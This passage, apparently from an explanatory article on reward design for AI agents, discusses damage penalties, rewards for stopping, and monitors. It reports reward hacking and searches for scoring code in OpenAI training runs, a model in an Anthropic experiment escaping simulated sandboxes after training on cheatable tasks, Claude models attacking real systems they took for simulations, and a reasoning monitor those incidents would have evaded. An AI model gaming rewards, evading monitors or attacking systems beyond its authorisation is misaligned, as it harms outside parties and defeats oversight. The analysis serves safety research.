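The reward in τ-bench also catches unwanted changes, because the final database must be identical to the expected one. A list of permitted changes is more flexible when a task has several good solutions, but someone has to write it. If the list leaves out a harmless log entry, the agent loses its reward for correct work.

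This all-or-nothing check deters frequent damage better than rare damage. Suppose the quicker method now damages other orders in only a share $q$ of runs, independently of whether it completes the task. Its average reward is $0.95(1-q)$, which is below the careful method's 0.90 only if $q$ is above about 5.3%. If $q$ is 1%, the quicker method still averages about 0.94, so training continues to favour it.

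The shop can subtract an additional penalty $L$ whenever damage occurs. With $q$ at 1%, the careful method earns more if

$$0.95 \times 0.99 - 0.01L < 0.90, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L > 4.05$$

The penalty must therefore be more than four times the reward for success. Even then, a group of 16 runs has only a 15% chance of containing a damaging one, so the agent may need many groups to learn from the penalty. The shop can speed this up by having the agent practise on cases where the damage is more likely.

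The delta also misses some bad behaviour. If an agent deletes an order and restores it before the run ends, the net change is zero, although in the live shop a customer might have found the order missing. The delta doesn't show reads of private data or payments to another company's server either. The check also needs a record of the agent's calls to catch these.

### Why an agent needs a reward for stopping

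A similar problem arises with tasks that have no solution. If stopping and failing both earn zero, and a reset removes any damage, the agent loses nothing by trying something reckless. Even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt look better than stopping.

OpenAI is extending its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The reward has to depend on whether the agent judged the task correctly, because a fixed reward for stopping would encourage it to give up. For example, if completing a task earned 1 and stopping always earned 0.3, an agent with a 20% chance of completing a difficult task would do better by not trying. Grading therefore requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and nobody may know this for the hardest problems.

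Any monitor that affects the reward can teach the agent to avoid detection. When Anthropic added a monitor for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it, but it doesn't describe the change in detail. A monitor that only stops a run creates less of this pressure than one that lowers the score, but an agent may still learn that undetected attempts last longer and earn more reward.

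### Whether bad habits carry over

The shop needs to know whether habits from practice runs persist when the agent moves to real work. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. As training went on, agents searched more often for hidden files or scoring code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and agents that should have worked alone also communicated more. OpenAI considers the reinforcement a possible contributor to the incident. But the model also became more capable over the same period, so it's impossible to tell from these trends alone how much the reward was responsible.

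In a more direct experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which an agent could earn the reward by cheating. It then tested the model in simulated cybersecurity incidents, where another language model produced the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training didn't misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

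Because the experiment includes the original model, it is good evidence that cheating in one set of environments can lead to harmful behaviour in others. It doesn't show how often that behaviour would reach real systems. It also doesn't isolate the effect of resets, because the 80 environments differed from sound ones in how easily a model could cheat, not in whether damage persisted.

Researchers could test resets by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same resets. Both would be rewarded for the result, but one would also be penalized for unrequested changes. Both would then work in a disposable shop where damage persisted from one task to the next. If the copy trained without the penalty deleted more unrelated records, the training reward would be the likely cause. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's analysis makes this comparison, so the size of the effect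 is unknown.

### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

An agent can also learn from practice to believe that the systems it meets aren't real. Anthropic's incidents show how much harm that belief can do, though the three models it studied in depth reasoned differently. Anthropic restarted these models from intermediate points in the recorded runs, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether their actions would change.

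| Model | What it concluded during the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | It attacked less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, until it realised that the target was real and stopped | It continued the attack in most reruns |

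In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now believes the models' reasoning was also biased towards explanations that let them continue. For example, separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw only individual tool results were much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system. The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring after the reruns, because it may have been luck.

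A model's stated belief is therefore a poor guide to what it would do with better information, and it can also mislead monitors. Anthropic found that a new monitor of its models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the harm as unreal when the model claimed to be in a simulation. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably. Monitoring should check where a request goes and what it changes, without accepting the agent's explanation.

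It is harder to measure how newer models would behave on real systems. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with a real system, or they might mistake it for a simulation as Mythos 5 did. Repeating the test on a real system would show which, but it would put that system at risk.

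The same uncertainty affects the refund agent's record on a branch. If the agent can tell the branch from the live shop, it may behave better or worse once its refunds are real. The shop could make the two look identical so that trials on the branch predict live behaviour more accurately. But an agent that can't tell them apart can make the PocketOS mistake of deleting live data that it believes is a copy.

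Developers can work around this by following Anthropic's advice to its testing partners and phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured. For the refund agent, "refund only the order in this request" is safer than "these refunds are not real". The shop can give the agent the same instruction on the branch and in live work, and use separate credentials to control which database it can change.
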